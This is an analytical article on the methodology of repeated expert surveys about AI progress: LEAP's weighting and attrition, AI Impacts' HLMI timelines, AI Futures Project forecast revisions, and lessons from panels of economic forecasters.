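| Staff of top AI labs | 18% | 8% | 16% |
| Living in North America | 60% | 67% | 62% |
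| Postgraduate degree | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Average age | 40 | 37 | 40 |

Effective Altruism is a movement that aims to use resources to do the most good, and many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The institute deliberately defines a tie to the movement broadly, counting anyone whose work focuses on AI safety.

The institute corrects the differences by *raking*, a standard method in opinion polling. Analysts adjust everyone's weight until the sample matches the target on one trait, then do the same for the next trait. Each adjustment slightly upsets the earlier ones, so they repeat the cycle until all the traits are close to their targets. If they used only the first two traits in the table, a respondent with ties to Effective Altruism would start with a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and anyone else with 86/72, or 1.19. The next step would multiply the weights of top-lab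 staff by 18/8, or 2.25, and everyone else's by 82/92, or 0.89. After one cycle, a lab employee without ties to the movement would have a weight of 2.69, six times the 0.45 given to someone with ties who works elsewhere.

The real procedure also adjusts for experience, age, gender, continent and education, and gives each of the four groups a quarter of the total weight. The institute chose this equal split because nobody knows the right balance between economists and computer scientists. Weighting typically left the experts' median forecast unchanged, and the largest shift was 0.38 standard deviations.

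This is reassuring about the traits that the institute measured, but not about the rest. Murphy and colleagues partly concede this when they warn that their traits may not capture all the variation in opinion. Lab employees who joined may differ from those who declined, perhaps because they are less busy or less worried about what their employer would think. If so, giving them more than twice the weight only makes their views count for more. In a wave of 300 experts, 8% is only 24 people.

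Because only 7% of the listed experts took part, their average forecast could be far from the average for the whole list. Suppose the participants expect AI to assist 20% of work hours on average, and the other 93% would have said 25%. The average for the whole list would be 24.65%, and weighting could close the gap only if traits such as age and education explained it. Weighting also can't help with experts the institute never listed, including the managers of ordinary firms.

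A constant bias would do less harm to a study of revisions than to a single survey. If the panel's forecasts are always five points too low, the changes from year to year are still right. But those changes would also be biased if the people who joined react to news differently from those who didn't, and the first survey can't show whether they do.

### When questions come back

For most of its first year, LEAP asked different questions in each survey. The institute planned to begin repeating questions in the second year but repeated the first one slightly early, in Wave 8, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For that question, members predicted how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, using a ten-level scale by the statistician and writer Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters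 completed both surveys, about nine months apart, and their average answers rose.

LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) and the paper on the first three waves both came out on 10 November 2025, between members' two answers, so by spring 2026 any member could have read how the panel had answered the first time. This feedback could pull answers towards the median, but the institute regards it as a benefit and also intends to show members how accurate they have been.

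The panel can also ask only a limited number of questions. The institute completed nine surveys in roughly the first twelve months, so "monthly" has meant about every six weeks. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) dates the publication of Wave 5 to 23 February 2026, some eight months after the launch. At nine surveys a year, an expert who completes all of them earns about $1,500. Nine surveys of five or six questions make roughly 50 questions, and repeating them all would fill the second year, so the institute has to choose which ones to repeat. In a three-year project, a question asked once a year gets three or perhaps four readings, which is few for tracking a slow change.

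### Other repeated surveys

Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. They note that the 2019 and 2022 surveys of machine-learning researchers matched some respondents to their 2016 answers, but those were occasional follow-ups.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, runs a yearly survey that began with predictions for 2025. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks the 413 entrants on questions such as how well AI would score on coding and hacking benchmarks and how prominent AI would become as a public issue, then invites readers to enter for 2026. The organisers ranked people who forecast before OpenAI's o3 model arrived separately from those who forecast afterwards, since the later entrants knew more. LEAP could likewise separate forecasts made before and after big news that breaks during a wave.

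The AI Futures survey's organisers can grade answers about a year after people give them, so they quickly learn who forecasts well. But people choose whether to enter, and the organisers can't calculate how entrants differ from experts in general because they have no list of people to compare them with. The survey's questions about a single year are also a poor fit for changes that take a decade.

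The survey by Karger and colleagues is closer to LEAP in subject and shares several of its researchers. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. Its scenarios show in more detail how experts connect AI progress to jobs and inequality than LEAP's short monthly surveys can. It would become a longitudinal panel only if the researchers surveyed the same people again.

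## How have expert forecasts about AI moved since 2016?

AI researchers surveyed since 2016 have moved their expected date for human-level AI about two decades earlier, with nearly all of the change coming after 2022. These surveys question new people each time. Studies that questioned the same people again found smaller or less certain changes, and one well-known group of forecasters moved its dates later, then earlier again.

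### Four surveys of AI researchers

The longest record is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Each time, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI venues when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when they expected machines to be able to take over every occupation. It told them to assume that science continues without major disruption.

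| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2022 date comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies a 2022 date of 2060, but the one-year difference hardly matters here. AI Impacts published the latest results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio (2026), a Hungarian financial news site, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

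AI Impacts calculates the HLMI date by fitting a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reaches 50%. This is not the median researcher's date, and a confident minority can move it a long way. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the group's date is 2042, although two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer. If the first researcher had said 60%, the average would be 40% and the group's date would be later.

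The group's forecast put HLMI 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the two forecasts. The forecast date also moved 19 years earlier, by only one or two years between 2016 and 2022, 12 or 13 between 2022 and 2023, and another five in the 14 months to December 2024.

The forecasts for occupations are a useful check because the two questions sound so similar. In 2024, respondents put full automation 56 years later than HLMI, although it is hard to see which occupation would be safe once machines can do every task better and more cheaply. Portfolio reports that the survey's researchers can't fully explain the gap. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier, while the full automation date moved almost 30 years later. Both dates have moved earlier in every survey since 2022. The recent direction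 is therefore the same under both wordings, but the number of years depends on the wording, and there is little sign of any trend before 2022.

Part of the jump in 2023 could be due to a change in who was surveyed. AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on methods that the larger pool made little difference to answers about extinction risk, but that doesn't settle whether it affected the dates. Recalculating the 2023 date using only authors from the original two conferences would settle this.

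The five-year shift in the forecast from 2023 to 2024 is easier to interpret because AI Impacts drew both samples from the same six venues. The main worry is that, as Portfolio reports, the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at these venues. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, their absence makes the group's date too late, by more each year. In 2023, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also only 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier.

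The same surveys asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general version of this question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across the three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave a chance of at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, that combined median would have been below 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. Concern probably rose, but by less than the medians suggest.

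AI Impacts collected the answers to the latest survey 21 months before releasing them, so the series doesn't show how researchers reacted to AI progress in 2025 or 2026.

### The same people, asked again

The first study to recontact earlier respondents found a change in the opposite direction, toward later dates. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and her colleagues recontacted researchers from the 2016 survey, whose date for a 50% chance of HLMI had moved from 2062 to 2076. Researchers surveyed for the first time gave 2060 for a similar milestone, almost the same as the full 2016 sample.

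The two full samples show no change in opinion between 2016 and 2019, but the recontacted researchers' forecast was 14 years later in 2019 than in 2016. This is weak evidence that individuals became more cautious, because the recontacted group was small and the change was not statistically significant. The same survey also found earlier dates for several near-term milestones. Still, it doesn't support the idea that individual researchers were steadily shortening their timelines in the late 2010s.

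The 2022 AI Impacts survey also had some matched respondents, but its published forecast of 2059 pools everyone's answers, so we can't tell from it whether the matched respondents had changed their minds.

The most recent matched comparison comes from the first question that LEAP repeated. Members assigned probabilities to the levels that AI might reach on Silver's scale by 2040. An expert who gave 50% to level 7 (a technology of the decade) and 50% to level 8 (a technology of the century) would have an expected level of 7.5. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the average expected level between the two rounds, using only people who answered both times.

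| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An increase of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level, a noticeable but not dramatic change for nine months. The superforecasters moved about twice as far and halved their distance from the experts. The public barely moved, so its distance from the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81.

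Individual answers changed much more than these averages. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. Among the 264 matched experts and superforecasters, this would mean about 40 large increases and 29 large decreases. One level is a big change, equal to the difference between credit cards and electricity. The average rise is the net result of many large changes in both directions, and a statistical test would be needed to show whether it exceeds ordinary noise.

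The institute also reports the level that each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts choosing "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". These shifts look larger than the changes in the averages, partly because a small change in probabilities can change someone's most likely level. An expert who moves three percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 may change her most likely level, but her expected level rises by only 0.03. Some of the new votes for level 8 may also have come from experts who had previously favoured level 9.

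The institute's post about these results is titled *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the repeated question was about AI's importance, not its timing. The post also gives the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence, 2050, with no earlier answer to compare it with. That date can serve as a baseline for later surveys, but it can't extend the AI Impacts series, which defines its milestone differently and calculates group dates in a different way.

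### Forecasters who revise in public

The AI Futures Project publishes its authors' forecast dates and their reasons for changing them. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve very rapidly.

The group's dates were moving later even before the scenario came out. In January 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its authors, still gave 2027 as his median for artificial general intelligence. By April his median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the authors kept the scenario in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. By August his median was the end of 2029.

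| Forecast made | By | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | Artificial general intelligence | 2027 |
| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | Artificial general intelligence | 2028 |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | Artificial general intelligence | End of 2029 |
| December 2025 | The group's model | Automated Coder | May 2031 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
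| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | All authors of the update | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |

The table isn't one continuous series, because the milestone changes twice and the December 2025 date comes from a model, whereas the others are personal judgements. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI that can take over all of AI research.

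The forecasters gave several reasons for changing their dates. Kokotajlo attributed his move to 2028 mainly to an argument by his colleague Eli Lifland and another researcher, Nikola Jurkovic, but he suspected that it had convinced him because an apparent slowdown in AI training had already shaped his intuitions. The later date in December 2025 came largely from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before that point. Isshiki's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026), a column for a Japanese technology site, reported the model's central values as May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Someone who saw only the new dates might have assumed that AI progress had been disappointing.

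By August 2026 the group had a simpler way to estimate the date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much AI speeds up coding at the leading companies. They call this factor the *uplift* and assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that it would need to reach 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. Uplift minus one therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. A doubling time of 3.6 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, would give November 2027 instead. He thought the employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but that this would distort the doubling time only if the bias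 had been growing significantly. He chose five months because he partly deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

This is much easier to interpret than a revised date alone. If Kokotajlo later moves from May 2028 to November 2027, readers can see whether he changed the doubling time, today's uplift or the target. When a panel member changes one probability by ten points, readers can't see why unless she explains it.

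In its August update, the group described its dates as only slightly earlier than before, and estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Three months later, it published an update whose title, as listed in the references of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The biggest reason for the change was a new report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

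In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as moving his median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027. In August, Lifland had given a 10% chance that even the less demanding Automated Coder would arrive by June 2027, and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. A three-year move is less surprising given a range that wide.

Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but criticised its timing. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months, and he thought that many people who reacted to the METR report were correcting an earlier failure to update. He also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while the group considered it likely. The group's timing is partly defensible, because an outside estimate deserves more weight than a company's account of itself.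 But the criticism applies to revisions in general, since a forecaster may change her date when a report comes out even though most of the evidence had accumulated earlier.

On Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts and update them at any time, the combined forecast date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026, while LEAP's experts were raising their estimates of AI's importance. The Metaculus question defines the term narrowly, as a single system that passes several specified tests, including a version of the Turing test and the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The date could move later just because nobody runs all the tests on one system. The combined forecast also depends on who has updated recently, so it mixes changes of mind with changes in participation.

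### Why the records disagree

The four records differ in their questions, their people and what those people stand to gain.

| Record | Who answers | What they forecast | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | A new sample of published researchers | When HLMI is as likely as not | About $50 for taking part |
| LEAP | The same experts, superforecasters and members of the public | How important AI will be by 2040 | Payment for each survey, plus prizes |
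| Metaculus | Anyone who chooses to forecast | When one system passes a set of tests | Points and a public track record |
| AI Futures Project | Its own named authors | When AI can take over coding or AI research | Reputation and influence |

Some of the disagreement disappears when the questions are compared. When Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to the end of 2029, he had no reason to expect AI to matter less in 2040, because both dates leave a decade or more for the effects to spread. He could have raised his answer to LEAP's question at the same time, if he had also come to think that businesses would adopt AI quickly. But someone who moves their date from 2045 to 2035 should change their answer about 2040 a great deal. LEAP's question therefore best detects changes of mind among people who doubt that powerful AI will arrive before 2040.

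Forecasters also differ in how much effort they put in. AI Impacts' respondents spend about a quarter of an hour on the whole survey, so they have only a minute or two to estimate when HLMI will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast for a living and have built several models. Their reasoning deserves more weight than a quick guess, but colleagues who discuss the same evidence are not independent sources. The thousands of AI Impacts respondents are less likely to share one argument, although most of them read the same news.

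The incentives are harder to judge. AI Impacts pays people for taking part rather than for accuracy, and nobody can check their answers about HLMI for years. Metaculus users build a public record, which encourages careful forecasts on questions that will resolve soon. The AI Futures Project's forecasters publish under their own names, which puts their reputations at risk, but they also campaign for slowing AI development, and readers may suspect them of preferring alarming dates. However, they moved their dates later throughout 2025, the year *AI 2027* brought them the most attention, which counts against that suspicion.

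## What happens to the record when experts leave and join?

When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated its question about AI's importance in 2040, it compared only the people who had answered both times. Comparing all 2025 respondents with all 2026 respondents would have mixed changes of mind with *turnover*, the loss of some members (*attrition*) and the arrival of others. A change in the average caused only by who answers is a *composition effect*.

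### Splitting a change into three parts

Suppose 100 experts forecast what share of US working hours AI will assist in 2030, and their average is 20%. A year later, 20 of them have left and the other 80 repeat their original forecasts. The leavers had averaged 28% and the stayers 18%, so the panel's average falls to 18%. If 20 newcomers who average 8% then join, the average falls to 16% (0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 8), four points below the first wave, even though no expert changed their forecast.

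The same arithmetic works for any panel. Let S₁ and S₂ be the stayers' averages in the first and second waves, L the leavers' average in the first wave, and E the entrants' average in the second. Let *l* be the leavers' share of the first wave and *e* the entrants' share of the second. Then:

first average = (1 − *l*) × S₁ + *l* × L = S₁ + *l* × (L − S₁)

second average = (1 − *e*) × S₂ + *e* × E = S₂ + *e* × (E − S₂)

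Subtracting the first from the second gives:

change = (S₂ − S₁) + *e* × (E − S₂) − *l* × (L − S₁)

The first term, S₂ − S₁, is the stayers' revision. The second is the gap between entrants and stayers, multiplied by the entrants' share. The third is the gap between leavers and stayers, multiplied by the leavers' share, and it is subtracted because the leavers' answers are no longer counted. In the example, the change is 0 + 0.2 × (8 − 18) − 0.2 × (28 − 18) = −4, half due to the entrants and half to the leavers.

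Turnover can also reverse the direction of a change. Suppose a panel's average forecast is 20%, and the experts who stay raise theirs from 18% to 20.5% on average. If losing the leavers lowers the panel's average by 2 points and adding the entrants lowers it by another 2.5, the average falls to 18%, even though the experts who stayed have become more optimistic about AI's spread.

By the formula, if 5% of the members leave and their forecasts were 10 points above everyone else's, the average falls by only half a point. But losses add up over a long project. A panel that loses 15% of its remaining original members every year keeps 61% of them after three years and about 10% after fourteen. Of 300 experts recruited in 2026, about 30 would still be answering in 2040.

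Most of LEAP's headline results are medians, but the formula above is for averages. The institute could still split a change in a median by calculating four medians in order: everybody in the first wave, the stayers in the first wave, the stayers in the second wave, and everybody in the second wave. The three differences between successive medians add up to the total change. These differences can be erratic in a small group, though. If five experts forecast 10%, 12%, 20%, 30% and 35%, and the one who forecast 35% leaves, the median drops from 20% to 16%.

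A composition effect can reflect a real change in the field, so removing it is not always right. If the 20 leavers have retired and the 20 entrants are young researchers who replaced them, 16% may fairly describe what the field now thinks. A government that wants current expert opinion should probably use that figure. Someone who wants to know whether a year of evidence changed experts' minds needs the stayers' revision. An institute can serve both by publishing all three parts.

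### Turnover in surveys of economic forecasters

Economists have dealt with this problem the longest. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected quarterly forecasts of inflation, growth and similar variables since 1968, with about 40 people responding each time in recent decades. The European Central Bank began a similar survey in 1999 and averages a little under 60 respondents. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022) explain in *Surveys of Professionals* that people join, leave and skip rounds in both surveys, and that participation in the European one has declined somewhat.

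Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) studied how to interpret the average forecast when a panel's membership keeps changing. The average can move differently from the forecasts of the people who are always present. They argued that analysts may ignore turnover only if the survey recruits at random from a stable population of forecasters and people's decisions to answer are unrelated to their beliefs about inflation.

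Neither condition is likely to hold for a panel on AI. The population of AI experts isn't stable, because it is growing quickly. Beliefs could also affect who stays. A researcher convinced that AI will transform the economy may join a lab and have no time for surveys, while one who thinks AI is overhyped may tire of the questions. These departures would push the average in opposite directions, and an institute can't know in advance which will be more common.

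Turnover matters more because differences between forecasters seem to last. In the research that Clements and colleagues review, forecasters who are higher than their peers tend to stay higher. Rich and Tracy sorted the European survey's members into four groups by how far their forecasts were from everyone else's, and found that people tended to remain in the same group from one survey to the next. They also found that a forecaster's confidence changes slowly and is largely a personal trait. Replacing a confident person with a cautious one can therefore change a panel's apparent uncertainty for years.

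A panel can seem to become surer of the future because its unsure members have stopped answering. Suppose 75 experts each give a range of 10 points between their 25th and 75th percentiles, and 25 others give a range of 30 points. The average range is 15 points. If 10 of the less certain experts leave, it falls to 13.3. Such departures seem most likely in turbulent periods, when an honest forecast takes more work and unsure experts may decide they have nothing useful to say. An institute that reported only the narrower range would falsely reassure policymakers when they most needed a warning.

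Entrants may differ from existing members in skill as well as opinion. Clements has found some evidence that people who join the US survey give less accurate probability forecasts than those already on it, but so few join each time that the finding is uncertain. It might not apply to AI panels, where newcomers may have worked more closely with recent systems than existing members have.

Turnover also makes it harder to give better forecasters more weight. The ideal weights depend on how large each person's errors usually are and how closely different people's errors move together. For 40 forecasters, that means 40 error sizes and 780 correlations, and each correlation can be estimated only from quarters in which both people answered. Capistrán and Timmermann (2009) pointed out that missing forecasts leave few observations for these estimates. A plain average may therefore be more accurate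 than estimated weights, even though the ideal weights would be better in theory.

Capistrán and Timmermann also tried filling in the missing forecasts. They used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which guesses the missing values, fits a simple model to the completed data, uses the model to improve the guesses, and repeats the last two steps until the guesses settle. Clements and colleagues note that few researchers fill in missing survey forecasts this way. A three-year panel that asks each question three or four times would have even less data to work with, unless it estimated people's accuracy from many different questions at once.

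### Grading only the people who stayed

*Survivorship bias* is the error of judging a group by the members who remain in it. Suppose 60 experts miss the outcome by 5 points on average and 40 others miss by 15, so the whole panel's average error is 9 points. If 20 of the weaker forecasters leave, the panel's average error falls to 7.5 points, even though no forecaster has improved.

LEAP could run into this problem because the institute plans to show members how accurate their past forecasts were, and someone who learns that she is near the bottom might lose interest. The bias could also go in the opposite direction, because the most capable forecasters may be the busiest, and an AI company may hire them. Either way, a member's forecasts stay on file after she leaves, so the institute can grade a 2025 forecast about 2030 even if its author resigned in 2026. It should score everyone who made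 a forecast and then, separately, those still on the panel. The difference between the two scores would directly measure survivorship bias.

Comparing individuals is harder, because people who answer at different times face questions of different difficulty. Suppose Ana answered in 2026 and 2027, when forecasters typically missed by 2 points, and she missed by 2 both times. Ben made the same errors in those years, then also answered in 2028 and 2029, when the typical miss was 10 points and he missed by 8. Ana's average error is 2 points and Ben's is 5, but only because Ben's average includes the two harder years. If an analyst divides each error by the typical error that year, Ana averages 1 and Ben averages 0.9, so Ben is slightly better.

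D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan (2012) used this kind of adjustment on the US survey. An earlier study by Christensen and colleagues could examine only three people because it needed forecasters with long, complete records. D'Agostino and his co-authors could include far more. They compared the forecasters' scores with those expected if the forecasts had been assigned at random. After removing a group of poor performers, they found little sign that some forecasters were notably better than others.

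Rich and Tracy reached a different conclusion in later research on the European survey. They found strong evidence of differences in accuracy, and also found that some people did relatively better in calm periods and others in volatile ones. If the same is true of AI experts, a ranking based on two calm years wouldn't show whom to trust in a volatile one.

### How many experts has LEAP lost?

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2 and by 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. The 23% figure can't be right for experts. LEAP's Wave 2 report counts 277 experts, so a 23% fall would mean about 360 completed Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. The fall was therefore at most 18%, from 339 to 277, and smaller if some of the 339 joined after Wave 1.

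The second figure also seems to cover more than the experts. Murphy and colleagues give the drop from Wave 2 to Wave 3 for each group, and these drops can be combined with the Wave 2 counts.

| Group | Completed Wave 2 | Fall by Wave 3 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 63 | 4.7% | 3 |
| Economics | 60 | 1.7% | 1 |
| Industry | 57 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Policy | 97 | 7.2% | 7 |
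| All experts | 277 | 5% | 14 |
| Superforecasters | 58 | 3.5% | 2 |
| Public | 1,022 | 3.8% | 39 |
| Everyone | 1,357 | 4% | 55 |

The published 4% matches the last row, and the 23% probably does too. If it does, Wave 1 had about 1,760 people, of whom at most 339 were experts and 60 were superforecasters. That leaves at least 1,360 members of the public, which fits the paper's total of about 1,400. Most of the early loss would then have been among members of the public, who earn far less than the experts and typically spend 29 minutes on each survey. The experts' retention is better than the published figures suggest.

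The differences between expert groups are too small to interpret. Policy researchers had the largest percentage fall, but that was about seven people, compared with three in industry. The figures are also net changes in completions, so a fall of 14 could mean that 14 experts left for good, or that 30 skipped the wave and 16 others returned. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, stress that attrition can be temporary or permanent and that researchers often can't tell which at the time.

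The best evidence on longer-term dropout is that 264 experts and superforecasters completed both Wave 1 and Wave 8, about nine months apart. At most 339 experts and 60 superforecasters completed Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who completed it also completed Wave 8. The institute's post doesn't include separate retention figures for the two groups.

Losing up to a third of the first respondents is a serious gap, but it could cancel the change the institute reported only if the missing experts' views had changed very differently from the others'. The experts who answered both times raised AI's expected importance by an average of 0.20 levels on Silver's scale. If a third of the experts were missing, they would need to have lowered their answers by an average of 0.40 levels, twice as far in the opposite direction, for the original group to show no change.

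As the waves accumulate, "completed at least one survey" describes the panel less well. LEAP has since reached Wave 10 (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*), so the phrase covers both someone who answered once in 2025 and someone who answered all ten surveys. A small table with each wave would help readers more, and could list how many experts answered, how many of them had also answered Wave 1, and how many were new.

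Turnover could even change the official answers to questions that the institute will settle by polling the panel, such as which of three scenarios of AI progress best matches the world in 2030, or whether certain weaknesses of AI systems are still serious. Suppose 48 of 100 experts agree that AGI exists, just short of the majority that the institute requires. If 10 of the 52 who disagree leave the panel, 48 of the remaining 90 agree, which is 53%, and the question would resolve as "yes". For votes like this, the institute should also report the result among people who were members when it first asked the question.

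### Experts who change jobs

A panel's composition can change even if nobody leaves it. SSRS's *Panels They Are a-Changin'*, a survey company's account of research on a national panel, points out that the people who stay change after they sign up. In an ordinary panel, they may marry or move house. Among AI experts, the most important change is probably a move from a university to a company that builds AI models.

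LEAP sorts people by the job they hold when they enrol. A researcher found through a widely cited computer science paper counts as an industry expert if she works at a lab when she enrols. This is sensible for a single survey, but over several years the institute also has to decide how to treat people who change jobs after enrolling.

A group's average can change when an expert changes jobs, even if nobody changes their forecast. For example, ten academics might forecast 20% on average, and ten lab employees 40%. One academic, who forecasts 35%, then takes a job at a lab and keeps her forecast. The academics' average falls to 18.3% because they have lost one of their higher forecasts, and the lab employees' average falls to 39.5% because her forecast is below their average. Both groups appear to have become less optimistic, but the average of all twenty people is still 30%.

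The panel's overall result can also change if the institute gives each group a fixed share of the weight, as LEAP does. If academics and lab employees each count for half, the combined forecast falls from 30% to 28.9%. To avoid this, the institute should use one set of categories and weights for both waves whenever it measures a revision. It can still use people's current jobs to describe what lab employees or academics think today.

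To keep these records, the institute has to ask members about their jobs regularly. The CFO Survey is a quarterly survey of financial executives run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve banks. It asks its members to update their firm's details in the first quarter of every year, according to *Methodology* by Graham, Meyer and colleagues. An AI panel could ask its members to update their employer details every year too.

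The institute also has to decide whether a place on the panel belongs to the person or to the employer. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters uses an anonymous number to link each forecaster's answers over time. When a forecaster changes jobs, the number moves with her if the forecasts seem to be her own and stays with the company if they seem to be the company's. Leaving the number with the company makes sense for a bank whose forecast comes from a team and a model. But when a new economist takes over the number, a difference between two people can appear in the data as a revision, so an expert panel that studies changes of mind should always follow the person.

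A new job may also change what someone believes. A professor who joins a lab sees unreleased models, hears her colleagues' opinions and perhaps owns shares in the company. If she raises her forecast, her revision is real, but it doesn't show that the public evidence has become more convincing. Analysts can compare people who moved with those who stayed in similar jobs. Some LEAP members already decline to answer questions where they have inside information, so analysts should also expect movers to skip more questions, and the panel may lose their answers on a topic just as they learn most about it.

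### Keeping people on the panel

The simplest way to deal with attrition is to prevent it. In a review of surveys of older people, Wagner and colleagues divide the causes into three: researchers can't locate someone, can locate them but get no reply, or get a refusal. Well-known experts are easy to locate, but many people register with a university or company email address that stops working when they change jobs. Asking for a personal email address at enrolment would avoid some of these losses.

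The US Health and Retirement Study asks its members to name a friend or relative who can help find them. In 2018, members who had named someone were 18.5 percentage points more likely to respond than those who hadn't, and by 2022 the gap was 28.1 points. Wagner and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of this comes from using the contacts, because people willing to name a friend may also be more willing to take part. Refusing to give a contact is at least a useful early sign that someone may drop out.

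Another study in their review found that people's answers about whether they planned to move were a good predictor of who would be hard to find later. For experts, the equivalent question is whether they expect to change employer in the next year. Between waves, the institute could contact members who say yes and ask how they want to continue.

The CFO Survey's organisers changed it from a repeated cross-section to a panel and cut the number of topics in the questionnaire, partly to keep people from leaving. They send three reminder emails in each two-week survey period. In the second week, they phone new members who haven't answered, in case the emails aren't arriving, and members who have missed the previous two quarters. They remove members who have missed three quarters if they can't reach them after two more calls.

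A removal rule like this determines when an expert who skips surveys counts as having left, so it should suit the panel's schedule. Three missed quarterly surveys cover nine months, but three missed LEAP waves would cover only about four. An expert could easily miss that many waves because of a sabbatical or the launch of a new model, and removing her would make a temporary absence permanent.

### Correcting for the people who left

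Some experts will leave anyway, and analysts have several ways to handle the gap. We can compare them using the first example, where the experts who stayed raised their forecasts by 2.5 points on average, but the panel's published average fell by 2 points because of who left and joined.

*Matched reporting* uses only the 80 people who answered twice and gives the 2.5-point rise. It is simple and removes the gaps between groups. But as an estimate for the original 100, it assumes that the leavers would have changed their forecasts by the same average amount as the stayers.

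*Weighting for dropout* relaxes that assumption. It resembles the weighting LEAP uses to correct for who joined, but has the big advantage that analysts know how the leavers answered before they left. Suppose that in the first wave 40 experts forecast 32% and 60 forecast 12%, and that 24 of the high group and 56 of the low group stay. (These numbers give the same averages as before, 18% for stayers and 28% for leavers.) Each stayer in the high group gets a weight of 40/24, or 1.67, and each stayer in the low group gets 60/56, or 1.07. If the high group raises its forecasts by 6 points on average and the low group by 1, the weighted revision is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1, or 3 points. Matched reporting gave 2.5 because the high group, which raised its forecasts more, also lost more members.

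These weights work only if the people who left were similar to those who stayed and had given similar first answers. They also make the results depend heavily on a few individuals. If a panel starts with 24 lab employees and eight leave, each of the remaining 16 must represent one and a half people on average.

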